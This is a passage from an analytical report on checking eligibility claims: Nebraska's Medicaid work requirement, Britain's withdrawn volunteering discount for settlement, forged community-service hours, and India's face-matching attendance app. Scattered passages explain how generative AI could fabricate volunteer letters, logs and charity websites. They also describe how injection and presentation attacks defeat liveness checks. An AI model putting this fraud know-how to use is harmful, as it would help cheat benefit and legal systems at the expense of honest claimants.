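Nebraska already relies on people's word where it has no data. If its own records do not settle a case, the state sends out a declaration form. Nebraska DHHS's *Work Requirements* limits the form to volunteering, education, work programmes, caring for a disabled person and certain exemptions, so it does not cover paid work. For now the form asks only for a declaration, so someone could falsely claim 80 hours at a food bank without using AI.

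Few people in Nebraska seem to have relied on volunteering to keep their Medicaid coverage. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) analysed the state's first figures, released in September. Of 2,449 people who renewed their coverage by showing a qualifying activity, 97% met the $580 income test. That leaves roughly 70 people who qualified through volunteering, study, training or hours of low-paid work combined. Even if all of them had lied, the cost would have been small. Far more people, 61% of those who kept their coverage, were exempt, mostly because they were parents or medically frail. Falsely claiming to care for a disabled relative would also save more effort than faking a volunteering record, because a carer who lives with or is related to the person does not have to reach 80 hours.

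Over the same period, at least 1,090 people lost coverage or had their applications refused because of the requirement. Of those who lost coverage at renewal, 92% had not supplied the information the state asked for. Another 4,434 applicants failed to enrol for "any other reason", a category the state has not explained.

The Georgetown centre attributes the losses to red tape. That is probably true of many cases, but the 92% does not prove it, because people who had done nothing to qualify might also see no point in replying. To separate the two groups, somebody would have to ask the people who dropped out what they had been doing. Nebraska has acknowledged one sort of mistake by promising to reprocess the cases of people who lost coverage despite living in a county with a temporary hardship exemption, such as one hit by wildfires.

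These numbers are early because Nebraska is checking people only as their renewals fall due, and most of the roughly 70,000 people in the expansion group had not yet been checked. The Urban Institute, a research group, estimated that about 25,000 of them could lose coverage, according to The Washington Times (2026).

### Arkansas and Georgia

Other states tried this before Nebraska. During Donald Trump's first term, CMS gave 13 states permission to attach work requirements to Medicaid, but only Arkansas and Georgia launched them. Arkansas began in 2018, and a court struck its policy down the following year. By then, CBS News reports, about 18,000 adults had lost coverage. More than half of them reported delaying medical care, and over 60% said they had put off taking medicine because of the cost.

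Georgia applied its requirement, in a programme called Pathways, to people seeking new coverage instead of those who already had it. The programme enrolled about 8,000 people in its first two years and cost $110 million, or nearly $14,000 per person. Some of that was presumably one-off spending, so the cost per person would be lower over a longer period. According to the Georgia Budget and Policy Institute, a think tank, the state turned down about 60% of applicants, often because they had not supplied a document such as a birth certificate or driver's licence. Those documents prove identity, so Georgia was losing people before it checked their hours.

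CMS similarly noted in its own rule that awareness, clear requirements, accessible reporting and administrative complexity can all affect whether people comply.

### The case for the requirement and against it

Supporters make moral and practical arguments for the rules. ABC News (2026) reported that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, called them "common sense" and doubted that 20 hours a week of work or volunteering was too much to ask of able-bodied young men. CMS argues that Medicaid for able-bodied adults should be temporary, that food and cash assistance already carry similar conditions, and that employment improves health and reduces isolation. Nebraska's Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, told Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump’s Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026) that the policy would help people move towards economic stability. Supporters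 also expect it to save the federal government $325 billion over ten years.

CMS accepts that work and health affect each other, which weakens the health argument for work requirements. Healthier people find it easier to hold a job, so workers' better health does not show that requiring people to work improves their health. Opponents cite research on earlier requirements that found no increase in employment.

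Their larger objection is that people will lose insurance they are entitled to. Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office, which produces estimates for Congress, expects the policy to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034. CMS projects that enrolment will fall by about 2.3 million, according to Mondaq's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule Imposing Medicaid Work Requirements for Expansion Populations*, though the two figures measure different things.

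Much of the disagreement is about who drops out. Checking hours costs money, so a large saving has to come from insuring fewer people. Supporters are getting what they wanted if those who drop out could work and choose not to. But if they are workers and carers who missed a letter, the saving comes from false rejection, the refusal of an honest claim because a check failed. The kind of ordeal Nichols and Zeckhauser described is a poor test of need here, because illness makes insurance more valuable but a 30-day deadline harder to meet.

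The two sides agree on more than the rhetoric suggests. When Dan Brillman, who runs Medicaid at CMS, announced the delay in November, he said that if data can show someone is working, "that person should not have to track down paperwork to prove it".

### How much AI-made evidence has turned up

None of these results documents a claimant using AI to make evidence, and they were unlikely to. Arkansas's scheme ended three years before ChatGPT was released, and Nebraska's first figures count people who sent nothing, not people who sent something false. For now, AI is more visible on the government's side. KFF, a health policy research organisation, names six states that are using it to help run the requirement, for tasks that include processing documents and matching data. They are Arkansas, California, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Oklahoma.

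That could become a weakness from 2028, when states must start asking for more documents. The AI models that Tan and colleagues tested missed most of the hardest fake photographs. That result may not apply to letters, and states may buy better software, but a system built to clear a backlog of paperwork is unlikely to flag a fake letter that looks tidy.

AI could also reduce the kind of coverage losses that states have already recorded. Software that can invent a volunteer log can just as easily explain a notice, find the right pay stub and return the form within the 30-day deadline. In Nebraska, most people who lost coverage at renewal had not supplied what the state asked for, so this help might keep more eligible people insured there than any new check on documents.

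## Can volunteer hours be verified?

An employer, a bank and a tax office all have records of a wage, but usually only the host organisation, the charity or public body where a person volunteers, has a record of their hours. Anyone who wants to confirm those hours therefore depends on that organisation and on how carefully its staff recorded them.

### How a volunteer record is made

Most records begin with a sign-in sheet, where volunteers write their names and the times they arrive and leave. A supervisor may initial it at the end of the shift. Later, a coordinator adds up the hours and either fills in a court or school's form or writes a letter. Some hosts instead use an app where volunteers enter their own hours and the coordinator approves them with a click.

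A letter confirming volunteer hours can be no more accurate than the sheet on which the hours were recorded. The coordinator who signs the letter in June may not have been in the building in March. If a volunteer left at noon but wrote that he stayed until five, the total will be wrong even if everyone who handled it afterwards was honest. An app has the same weakness, because a coordinator who clicks "approve" knows no more than one who adds up a column.

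Hosts have little reason to check hours more carefully. They benefit from the work whether or not the total is right, and refusing to sign could start a quarrel with someone who has helped them for free. Checking also takes time. If comparing one person's month with the rota takes ten minutes, 60 volunteers take ten hours a month. Some charities have nobody to spare for that, and a few described themselves as "one-person bands" in NCVO's *Charities raise serious concerns about government’s earned settlement proposals*. NCVO, the National Council for Voluntary Organisations, represents charities in England and was objecting to a plan that would have made their signatures far more valuable.

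### Britain's plan to reward volunteering

Settlement is the right to live in the UK permanently, and most migrants on a route to it could apply after five years. In November 2025, the Home Office's *A Fairer Pathway to Settlement* proposed a standard wait of ten years, which would be longer or shorter depending on the applicant's record. Applicants who had "worked in the community (volunteering, etc)" could have three to five years taken off, but the table of reductions did not specify how many hours they needed.

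Only an applicant's largest discount would have counted. Volunteering would have gained nothing for people who had earned more than £50,270 a year for three years, or for nurses or teachers after five years in public service, because they would already have had five years off. It would have mattered most to people on ordinary pay, many of whom could otherwise get only a one-year discount for advanced English. Every applicant also needed to earn more than £12,570 a year for at least three years, so the people with the strongest reason to volunteer would have had to fit it around low-paid work.

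They would also have had the strongest reason to cheat. A false letter might have saved them several years of waiting, which is worth far more than the $800 that faking one month of Medicaid hours would save. But the penalty was heavy too, since the government can revoke settlement obtained by deception. Even a small chance of being caught might have deterred most people, if the Home Office checked.

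The hours would have been hard to check because they might have been years old by the time anyone applied, and the charity could have closed or its coordinator left. NCVO's members also reported that the authorities often move asylum seekers to another area with little or no notice, so one person's hours might be spread across several towns. An honest applicant would have had to track down every host, which a forger could have avoided by inventing a single one.

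Some volunteering has no host. The Home Office defined volunteering as unpaid time spent on something that benefits the community, the environment, or people other than close friends and relatives, and it included informal help. Volunteering Matters, a national charity, told a parliamentary committee in written evidence in December 2025 that much of what migrants contribute is informal and so missing from official data. It cited Bloom, among other examples, a volunteer-led group in Nuneaton that helps Syrian and Arabic-speaking women deal with housing, schools and health services. If a member of such a group spends an evening on a neighbour's housing form, the neighbour is the only witness. Officials would have had to take the neighbour's word for it or leave the evening out. They would face the same choice over care at home under a participation income.

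### The charities' objections

NCVO gathered views from 314 organisations, of which 129 completed its survey. Of those 129, 97 (75%) opposed the proposals, 22 were undecided and 10 were in favour. In a February letter to the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, NCVO (2026) mentioned feedback from more than 300 organisations and then said 75% of those it had spoken to were opposed, although that percentage is based only on the 129 survey responses.

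Charities that chose to answer a survey about extra work for charities are not a neutral sample. But the scheme would have relied on charities to sign letters vouching for people, and could not have worked where they refused, so their willingness mattered more than it does in most opinion surveys. About 300 organisations also signed an open letter refusing to comply with the plan, according to Civil Society's *Home Office scraps migrant volunteering plans after sector pushback* (2026).

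Cost was one of their main complaints. They expected to have to report hours to the Home Office, check who was eligible, and arrange criminal-record checks for people without UK documents, without extra money. Some told NCVO they would have to divert resources from frontline services or stop offering volunteer places.

They also worried about the power the scheme would give hosts. If a manager's signature can save someone several years of waiting, that person may feel unable to refuse unsuitable or dangerous work. NCVO's members raised the possibility of modern slavery and of businesses posing as good causes. Reach Volunteering, a charity that matches volunteers with organisations, had "serious safeguarding concerns", according to Civil Society's *Charities raise ‘serious concerns’ as Home Office consults on migrant volunteering plans*. Better verification would not have helped, because an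 exploited person's timesheet can be accurate and the exploiter would willingly confirm it.

The wider public was more sympathetic to the idea. IFF Research's *Earned Settlement* analysed the 204,667 online responses to the government's consultation and found that 49% of individuals and 46% of organisations thought giving back to the community should shorten the wait. It was one of the more popular parts of a package that 84% of individuals disagreed with overall. These respondents were self-selected too, and nearly three-quarters of the individuals held visas, so many stood to gain.

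The 46% is hard to reconcile with the 8% of charities that supported the plan in NCVO's survey. The organisations that answered the government came from many sectors and included employers who sponsor visas, and most would never have had to sign a letter. The government also asked generally whether community work should count, whereas NCVO asked about the proposals themselves. Even in the government's consultation, people who wrote comments worried about how anyone would measure and record the hours.

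### Why the government dropped it

The government withdrew the volunteering discount on 2 November 2026. Civil Society reported that the government acknowledged in its response concerns that volunteering would be difficult to define, prove and assess consistently. Many respondents had argued that the discount would be unfair to people with caring responsibilities, disabilities or long working hours. Mahmood also cited problems with safeguarding and verification, and the response covered charities' fears that vulnerable people would be exploited.

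So the difficulty of verifying hours was one of several reasons for withdrawing the scheme, and most of the others would have remained even if every hour could have been proved. A care worker on 60 hours a week, for example, has no spare hours to record. The government never tried the scheme out, so its withdrawal isn't evidence of how much cheating there would have been.

The final rules reward things that officials can look up. The highest earners can settle after three years. People earning more than about £50,000 and some public service workers, such as doctors, nurses and teachers, can settle after five, and most others after ten, according to the Home Office's *Home Secretary unveils new rules for migrants settling in the UK* (2026). Applicants also need three years of National Insurance contributions, which employers normally deduct from wages. In *Earned settlement*, Mahmood (2026)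 told Parliament that the government would judge contribution by public service as well as money, but she listed only paid public service.

Employment records can be fraudulent too. In the same announcement, the Home Office complained of companies that had sponsored migrant care workers for jobs that did not exist, and reported stripping 1,800 exploitative employers of their right to sponsor. A charity that signs a volunteering letter usually has no such right to lose, so there is little reason to expect its letters to be more reliable than employment records.

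### Does a reward spoil volunteering?

Charities also had an objection that better checking could not resolve. NCVO told the home secretary that volunteering is by its nature "an act freely given", and that rewarding it with immigration status risked turning it into a transaction. According to WCVA, the Welsh volunteering body, the volunteering bodies of all four UK nations wanted it to remain a personal choice without coercion. The government's own definition supported their case, describing volunteering as something that should always be a free choice.

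Whether an hour worked in exchange for a shorter wait counts as volunteering could depend on the definition. If volunteering means unpaid time given freely, the hour doesn't count, and a record of it certifies something that did not happen. But nobody has to accept this definition. Courts and schools have long called compulsory hours "community service" and found them useful, and the food gets sorted whether or not the work counts as volunteering.

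There is also a factual claim that rewards change how people behave. NCVO's members predicted "tick-box" volunteering, in which people would be less motivated, leave as soon as they had their hours, and have poorer relationships with those they were meant to help. Volunteering Matters expected tying volunteering to immigration status to undermine trust and reduce participation. These predictions are plausible, but they rest on the judgement of people who manage volunteers, none of whom had run a scheme like this one.

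A reward would also make the record less informative, for the reason Spence gave about degrees. A person who has spent three years of Saturdays at a food bank without reward has probably come to care about the place. If the same Saturdays shorten the wait for settlement by four years, they show mostly that the person wants to settle, which the Home Office already knows from the application.

The Future Governance Forum, a think tank, replied to the charities in its own submission to the consultation, *A Fairer Pathway to Settlement* (2026), which pointed out that Britain already rewards volunteering. The university admissions system has long given points for volunteering through accredited schemes, and the NHS Cadets programme offers young people a route from volunteering into healthcare jobs. The think tank also cited research linking volunteering with social cohesion, and thought the policy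 could increase public support for migration by making migrants' contribution visible. It advised the government to keep the idea but delay the policy and design it with charities.

The examples do show that a reward need not ruin volunteering, but the rewards in them are much smaller. A student who gives up volunteering loses a few points on a university application, whereas a migrant could lose years of security. In the admissions example, the university also relies on an accredited scheme, so it does not have to judge a letter from an unknown charity. The research on cohesion is weaker support because the think tank describes the relationship as running both ways. Part of it may arise because people who already feel at home are more likely to volunteer.

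The same submission contains evidence that rewards can backfire. When Denmark lengthened the wait for permanent residence and added employment and language requirements, full-time employment among refugees fell by 30% and no more of them passed the language test, possibly because they gave up on a target they thought they could not reach. The Danish rules were requirements, so they are only a rough guide to what Britain's plan for optional discounts would have done. The Future Governance Forum similarly warned that if the volunteering threshold were too high, people might turn down paid work to meet it.

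### Forged hours in courts and schools

American criminal courts have exposed many faked hours. Submitting a false form can be a felony, and charges become public. In February 2019 two women in Floyd County, Georgia, went to jail without bond on felony charges of faking paperwork for court-ordered service, according to a list of such cases that Coyote Communications published that year. A New York teenager sentenced over a motor vehicle incident later faced two felony counts for allegedly faking proof of 25 hours.

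Staff made some of these discoveries by reading the paperwork, without special technology. A secretary in a Georgia probation office noticed a problem while reviewing a young man's 60 hours, and his father, who ran a city's parks department, lost his job over the forged signature. In Chester, New York, a town justice grew suspicious of a man's forms and checked whether he had done the service. Less than a year later, state police arrested a woman over paperwork given to the same court. Chester's defendants are probably not unusually dishonest, and a court that has caught one forger may check later forms more closely.

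The list cannot show how common cheating is, because it summarises press reports, mixes charges with convictions, and omits everyone who was never caught. It does suggest that the penalty for selling hours can be fairly light. The Illinois florist who set up a charity to sell letters received two and a half years' probation and 25 days in the sheriff's work programme. He also had to pay about $900 in costs and $25 a month for 30 months, or roughly $1,650 in total. Two sales at $1,000 a letter, the price the Connecticut kitchen director allegedly charged, would have covered that amount.

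Cheating on school service hours leaves fewer public records than cheating on court-ordered hours. A school that finds a forged form can make the student redo the hours without telling the police, so a lack of prosecutions is weak evidence of how often students cheat. Maryland requires 75 hours of service for a high-school diploma and Ontario requires 40, and Coyote Communications describes online forums where many people ask how to fake hours for graduation as well as for court. Parents may also sign the forms, and they want the student to graduate.

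Volunteer records can matter even more when university places depend on them. In 2020, a South Korean court sentenced the wife of a former justice minister to four years in prison for offences that included forging a university president's award for her daughter's volunteer work. The daughter had used the award to apply to medical school. The mother was a professor at the university that supposedly gave the award, which presumably made it more believable.

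None of this needed AI, since the cases on the 2019 list all predate ChatGPT and the Korean award was older still. The courts that have raised the use of AI did so about other kinds of documents, such as the apology letters in the New Zealand arson case and the false medical certificate in Tasmania, where AI was only suspected. People may not be using AI for service letters, or they may be using it without anyone noticing.

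Comparing letters with samples from AI tools, as the New Zealand judge did, would not help much with service letters. The resemblance counted against the defendant because a personal apology should not read like a template. But a genuine letter confirming 40 hours at an animal shelter usually does, and a busy coordinator may well have asked AI to write it.

### What AI adds and what it cannot supply

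AI saves the most effort on the material that accompanies the letter. A school may ask for a reflective log of what the student did and learned each week. A language model can write a whole term's entries, including recurring colleagues and plausible mishaps. AI can also give an invented charity a website and a year of newsletters, so that a probation officer who searches for its name finds something. Organisations with little substance could already pass checks without AI, as the Illinois florist's did.

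| Part of the record | Can AI make it? | What could expose a fake |
|---|---|---|
| Letter on headed paper | Yes | Contacting the host through details that did not come from the letter |
| Copy of a sign-in sheet | Yes | The host's original sheet for the same day |
| Reflective log | Yes | A conversation about what is in it |
| Website of an invented host | Yes | A visit to the address, or people the charity claims to have helped |
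| Entry in the host's own app | Only with access to an approver's account | The rota, or the host's opening hours |
| Supervisor who remembers the volunteer | No | Not applicable |

The claimant does not control any of the evidence in the table that could expose a fake. AI could have made the Texas nonprofit's records look neater, but Meals on Wheels would still have been closed on the Saturday in question.

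A supervisor's memory is useful for the same reason. Someone who worked beside a volunteer for 80 hours can usually say what she was like, which jobs she did and who else was on the shift. Preparing to answer questions about these details is much harder than producing a letter, although a seller of false hours could rehearse the answers.

People also forget honest volunteers. A big food bank may see hundreds of volunteers a month, and nobody may remember someone who packed boxes in a back room. Supervisors leave, and volunteers who speak little English may have talked to few people. An agency that treated "I don't remember her" as proof of fraud would reject many genuine claims. Calling within a few weeks, while the rota is still up, is fairer and more revealing than calling years later, as Britain's scheme might have had to do.

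### Service done at a screen

People who do community service online often have no supervisor who has met them. They can correct scanned newspapers, label photographs or translate leaflets from home, which suits those who are disabled, live far from any charity or look after children. The host can inspect the finished work, so in one respect online service is easier to verify than a morning at a beach clean-up.

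Finished work does not show who did it, though. An agent that can fill in an online survey could probably also correct a scanned newspaper page, and it could work through the night. If a scheme credits one hour for every 20 pages, a person who set an agent to correct 400 pages would receive 20 hours for a few minutes' effort. If the corrections were good, the library would have what it wanted, but the person would not have put in the time. That would matter much more to a court that had ordered the hours as a punishment than to the library.

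Hosts could time volunteers, but login times show only that a page was open. They could also look for implausibly fast work, but an AI agent can avoid detection by working slowly. The Library of Virginia's supervised sessions avoid both problems by having a witness in the room. Some online tasks already have a witness. For example, a child who has had an online tutor every Tuesday for a term can tell a teacher whether the same person turned up and whether the lessons helped.

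Companies that sell online hours have a bad record. The owner of the caffeine business described earlier pleaded guilty to a false-filing felony, and legal action also shut down another seller, Community Service Help, according to Coyote Communications. A test or timer on such a site is weak evidence that anyone did the work, because the operator earns money from people who pass. An operator's own count of the cheats it has caught is also weak evidence, unless a court or an outside auditor has reviewed the cases.

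Cravens, who runs the Coyote Communications site, defends genuine online volunteering and recommends a guidebook that she thinks would help courts judge whether an online programme is legitimate. A court could ask any host, online or not, to show that somebody at the organisation is managing the volunteer. Managing volunteers takes staff time, so a charity that does it for people at home loses much of the saving that made online service attractive. If courts and schools respond to AI agents by refusing all online hours, the people who lose most will be those who could not have volunteered any other way.

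## Can photographs, location and face matching prove that work was done?

Constant supervision is good evidence of work but expensive, and India has tried using phones for part of it. The Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Act, or MGNREGA, entitled rural households to up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. On 1 July 2026 a new scheme, VB-G RAM G, replaced it and raised the guarantee to 125 days. According to Prokerala's *Wages credited directly under VB-G RAM G scheme* (2026), the government expects the new scheme to cost more than 1.51 trillion rupees this financial year. Nearly all the frauds described below concern whether the people on the attendance list were at the worksite.

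### Two photographs a day

On a paper attendance roll, as on a charity's sign-in sheet, a supervisor can write down people who never came. In 2021 the Ministry of Rural Development launched an app, the National Mobile Monitoring System (NMMS), to reduce this "proxy attendance", as Pandey calls it in *NMMS App*.

The supervisor photographs the workers at the start and end of each day. The phone attaches the time and its own location to each picture and uploads it. The ministry made the app compulsory in 2022 and told the Parliament of India that nearly every worksite would need two pictures a day from January 2023. Supervisors without a signal could take the pictures offline and upload them later.

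The location showed where the phone was, and the picture was supposed to show who was with it. But early versions of the app did not compare faces, so a picture of 20 people could support any list of 20 names. Chakradhar Buddha of LibTech India, a group that researches and campaigns on public services, wrote in The Wire that the app accepted photos of a tree or a blank wall, as well as reused images.

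The ministry came to a similar view. On 8 July 2025 it sent the states a letter listing at least seven kinds of misuse, according to *Rural ministry backtracks on digital-first attendance system for MGNREGS workers* in Down to Earth, which obtained the letter.

| Misuse | What a reviewer needs in order to notice it |
|---|---|
| Picture unrelated to the work | The picture |
| Photograph of an older photograph | The picture, examined closely |
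| More or fewer workers on the roll than in the picture | The picture and the roll |
| Numbers of men and women that do not match | The picture and the roll |
| Different people in the morning and the afternoon | Both pictures |
| No afternoon picture | The upload record |
| One picture on several attendance rolls | All the other rolls |

An attentive clerk could have noticed six of the seven, which suggests that few people looked at the pictures for several years. Only the last is hard for a human reviewer to catch, because the reviewer would have to remember every face from every other roll.

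The ministry responded by ordering manual checks. Village councils had to check every picture, and the blocks, districts and states above them had to check 20%, 10% and 5%. If a complicit council passes a fake and the higher offices choose their samples at random, there is about a 32% chance that at least one of them will check that picture. A supervisor who uploaded a fake every day for ten days would almost certainly have at least one checked, so in theory the system is a strong deterrent. However, the ministry provided no extra staff, and Buddha points out that in summer some areas generate thousands of pictures a day. A clerk with a few seconds for each picture may notice that one shows a tree but miss that another is a photograph of a photograph.

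Under the same letter, a worker with one picture would get half a day's wages, and a worker with none would get nothing. This gave supervisors a reason to take both pictures, but workers lost money if a phone broke or an upload failed. Workers could look up their pictures online for only 15 days, and many had no smartphone. Buddha reports that in the Nallamala forest, home to the Chenchu people, officials stopped offering work because they feared owing wages that the app had failed to record.

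### How face matching works

In autumn 2025 the ministry added face matching. Each worker first had to complete an electronic identity check, known as e-KYC, which stored a picture of their face linked to Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity number. From 1 November the app marked workers present only if their faces in the daily pictures matched the stored ones.

Face matching software turns a picture of a face into a long list of numbers, and is designed so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. It compares the list from a new picture with the one from a stored reference picture and accepts the match if their similarity exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine workers, whose faces may be sunburnt, older than in the reference picture or half in shadow.

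The same average error rate can cause very different harm, depending on how the errors are spread among workers. Suppose the software wrongly rejects genuine workers 1% of the time. If the errors are spread evenly, someone who works 100 days and needs 200 matches would fail twice and, under the half-pay rule, lose one day's wages. But if one worker in every hundred fails every time because her reference picture is poor, she loses the whole year's wages.

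Reports from worksites describe face matching that fails to record workers who are present. Venkateswarlu Kuruva and Buddha, writing in The Wire, describe a man with more than ten years on the scheme whose face failed to match three days running, although his identity check was complete. They also cite a worker in Telangana whom the app accepted only after he had put talcum powder on his face. In Raichur district, Karnataka, about 30 workers waited five hours while the app recorded one of them, and many of the rest left. According to field accounts from one district of Andhra Pradesh, attendance did not register properly for 30% to 40% of workers.

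Campaigners who want the government to withdraw the app collected these accounts, and the sites were not chosen at random, so the accounts do not give a national failure rate. They do show that when the software does not accept a worker who has come to the site, she has no other way to prove she is there, even though the supervisor can see her.

App failures can also create new opportunities for corruption. In one village that Kuruva and Buddha's team encountered, about 150 workers lost their attendance records because of faults in the app, and local officials asked for a lump sum to restore them. Under the paper system, corrupt officials could sell attendance to people who had not worked, but these officials wanted money from people who said they had.

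### The missing workers of Andhra Pradesh

Some people were removed from the register before they could fail a face match. LibTech India's *MGNREGA Worker Reductions During the Aadhaar e-KYC Rollout* (2025) compared the official figures for Andhra Pradesh on 8 October and 19 November 2025. In those 42 days the number of registered workers fell by 1.42 million (11.4%), from 12.47 million to 11.05 million. This drop is net of new registrations, so the number of people removed was larger.

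LibTech India's *MGNREGA Worker Deletions* counted about 2.7 million worker deletions nationally between 10 October and 14 November, against 1.05 million additions. In the previous six months, officials had deleted 1.52 million workers and added 9.88 million. Andhra Pradesh accounted for almost 1.6 million of the 2.7 million deletions.

LibTech's explanation is that officials were under pressure to finish the identity checks quickly. Senior officials tracked the percentage of workers who had completed them, sometimes daily, and removing workers who haven't completed the check from the register raises that percentage. If 60 of 100 workers have completed it, removing 20 of the other 40 raises the rate from 60% to 75%. On 19 November Andhra Pradesh reported 79% completion, but the same number of completed checks would have been about 70% of October's register.

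The timing and the procedure both support this account. Ministry rules issued in January 2025 allow deletion for reasons such as permanent migration, duplicate cards or the death of a whole household, but not for failing an identity check. Officials must publish a draft list 30 days ahead, put it to a village assembly and let people object. LibTech says, based on fieldwork in several districts, that officials took none of these steps.

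Other figures in LibTech's data weaken the case that the face checks themselves caused the deletions. Tamil Nadu had completed 67.6% of its identity checks and deleted only about 30,500 workers. Within Andhra Pradesh, the district of Alluri Sitharama Raju had checked 89% of its active workers (those who had worked at least one day in the past three years), and their number fell by only 0.5%. So a government can enrol faces quickly without removing large numbers of workers from the register. LibTech acknowledges this and attributes the deletions to a short deadline combined with unusually intense pressure in one state.

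Many of the deleted people may not have wanted work, either. The number of active workers in Andhra Pradesh fell by 620,000. The remaining 800,000 or so of the net fall was among people who had not worked a day in three years, some of whom will have died, moved away or registered twice. LibTech cautions that some of the removals were legitimate, and the government denies a direct link between the identity checks and the deletions. But 620,000 is a large number of recent workers to lose in six weeks, and even people who have not claimed for three years lose a safety net when they are removed from the register.

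Skipping the village assembly broke the procedure, but it does not prove that any particular person was eligible. Visiting the addresses of a random sample of deleted workers could show how many deletions removed fraudulent entries and how many removed eligible people, which the official totals do not show. In 2022–23, when the government made payments depend on Aadhaar, Andhra Pradesh deleted nearly 7.8 million workers from its register, and officials said this had removed fake and duplicate cards. LibTech asks why the register needed cleaning again so soon.

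### Old photographs in Jaisalmer

Face matching did not end fake attendance. In a video conference with the government of Rajasthan on 21 August 2026, seven weeks into the new scheme, the ministry learned of about 256,000 cases of duplicated photographs in the state's face checks. About 205,000 came from Jaisalmer district, according to webindia123's *Over 2 lakh cases of photo duplication detected in Rajasthan's Jaisalmer district* (2026). Nearly 60,000 came from a single village council, Pochhina.

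The state sent five teams to the villages, and in most areas they found neither workers nor any sign that work had been done. The official in charge, Hemant Swaroop Mathur, suspected that someone had built a copy of the official app to enter false data. The app was meant to work only within 50 metres of each site, but he also mentioned reports of supervisors marking attendance from farther away. Officials had already rejected many of the entries, but in some places they had paid wages for work that was never done. Mathur's inquiry was still under way when he spoke, so the extent of the fraud was not yet known.

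A copied app makes most of the other checks irrelevant. The location, time and face-match checks rely on the official app to report accurate data, and a copy can report any position, time or match result.

An old photograph can also correctly pass a face match. If the stored picture is of a woman named Sita and, in August, someone submits a photograph of her taken in July, the software should accept it because the face is hers. Face matching makes it harder to substitute one person for another, but it doesn't establish when a photograph was taken, which requires a separate check.

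The wages went straight into bank accounts, so whoever uploaded the pictures presumably needed the account holders' cooperation or control of their accounts. In the terms used for volunteering letters, the attester (the supervisor or someone above) was complicit, and probably some of the claimants were too. Honest workers elsewhere have to pass the same face match every day.

Similar reports have come from Uttar Pradesh, though on weaker evidence. The New Indian Express' *Attacking poor's rights while invoking Lord Ram* (2026) reported in October that Jairam Ramesh, a leader of the opposition Congress party, had circulated a press report of a copied app used to mark mass attendance from stored photographs. webindia123's *How much sin BJP left to commit in name of Ram?* (2026) reported that in November Ramesh said a second district was affected and that the government had issued a clarification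 about the first. Ramesh was attacking the ruling party, so his claims need more support than the Rajasthan figures, which came up in a meeting between officials and led to inspections.

### Liveness checks and the two ways round them

A liveness check tests whether a face belongs to a person present at that moment. Some checks ask the person to do something unpredictable, such as turn their head to one side or blink, because an old photograph cannot respond. Others only analyse the image for signs of a copy, such as the faint grid of a screen, the flatness of paper or lighting that falls wrongly on the skin. These are quicker, which matters when 50 people are queuing at a worksite, but they work only if the fake leaves a trace.

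People can defeat the check by showing the camera a printed photograph, a video on another phone, or a mask. Security specialists call this a presentation attack. Kuruva and Buddha's field observations suggest that the Indian app accepted a video of a worker's face as proof of attendance when the worker was somewhere else.

The other way is to bypass the camera. In an injection attack, someone feeds a picture or video into the software behind the camera, as though the camera had just taken it. No screen or paper is held up to the lens, so there is no grid or flatness to detect, and a check that is excellent at detecting printed photographs may be useless. Generative AI makes this method more dangerous because it can supply a moving face that turns or blinks on request. The copied app suspected in Jaisalmer would be a similar attack, but it would replace the software that performs the check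 as well as the picture that goes into it.

Better image analysis helps against a fake in front of the camera, but defending against injection requires the central system to confirm that the data came through the phone's real camera and the genuine app, on a phone that nobody has tampered with. Cameras that sign each image as they take it are one version of this approach.

The ministry's latest app tries both. Shivraj Singh Chouhan, the rural development minister, launched it on 23 October 2026. Developed with help from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, it includes liveness detection, security checks on the phone and measures against copying, according to Jagran's *अब नहीं मारी जाएगी असली मजदूरों की हक की कमाई* (2026). Software also compares pictures with one another, which no village clerk could do, and flags any that look reused.

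The bigger change may be to payments. Chouhan said that recording attendance no longer leads automatically to wages, because officials hold back wage lists and transfer orders until they have verified the entries. Nai Dunia (2026), a Hindi-language newspaper, reports that officials must also compare the claim with an electronic record of the work measured on site. Checking before paying matters because in Jaisalmer wages had gone out for work that inspectors later could not find, and stopping a payment is much cheaper than recovering it from hundreds of bank accounts.

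Delays hurt workers, though. The new law requires officials to pay wages weekly, or at most within 15 days of closing the attendance roll, and to compensate workers for late payment. If the software flags an honest worker's picture as a duplicate because she wore the same sari and stood by the same wall, she may wait for her wages while somebody decides whether it was really her. The new app has an alternative for elderly and disabled workers, for whom face matching may work poorly, and it still lets supervisors record attendance offline.

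It is too early to tell whether the app has stopped the fraud. On 29 November, Jagran's *VB G-Ram G में फर्जीवाड़े का नया तरीका!* (2026) reported fake attendance entries made through copied apps in Ghazipur, Chandauli and other districts of Uttar Pradesh, but it gave no dates for the entries, so they may predate the launch. Rampur had no cases, but officials there had stepped up monitoring of the district's 113,000 registered cardholders.

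### What an error rate would have to show

Press reports of the launch listed the app's features but gave no error rates. The two rates that matter for a liveness check are the share of each type of fake that gets through and the share of genuine people who are turned away. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing these checks, includes measures of both. A developer can make either rate look good by letting the other get worse. The standard covers fakes presented to the camera, so a good result under it does not show that a system resists injection.

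Retries give fakes more chances to pass. If a check stops 95% of fakes and each attempt is independent, a supervisor who can try ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. Limiting attempts would help, but honest workers need retries too. If the check wrongly refuses a genuine worker one time in ten, a second attempt cuts the chance of refusal to one in a hundred, again assuming independence. The failures were not independent for the man who failed on three consecutive days. A scheme could allow a couple of retries and then send the worker to a person who can look at her, which would handle both random refusals and those caused by a bad reference picture.

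The ministry could have learned some of this from a trial. When Buddha used India's freedom of information law to ask for documents on the original app's pilot, the reply was "No information available." Others who asked later were told that the pilot had taken place in Rajasthan. A useful trial would record the number of people at each site, the number the app accepted, and the share of deliberate fakes it caught. Randomised trials have examined biometric payment in India with similar aims, but the attendance app became compulsory about a year after its launch.

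### Photographs made by AI

The Indian frauds described so far used old pictures, and the reports don't mention anyone using AI to make new ones. There was little need to, because reusing a stored photograph was free and worked until the ministry began comparing pictures with one another.

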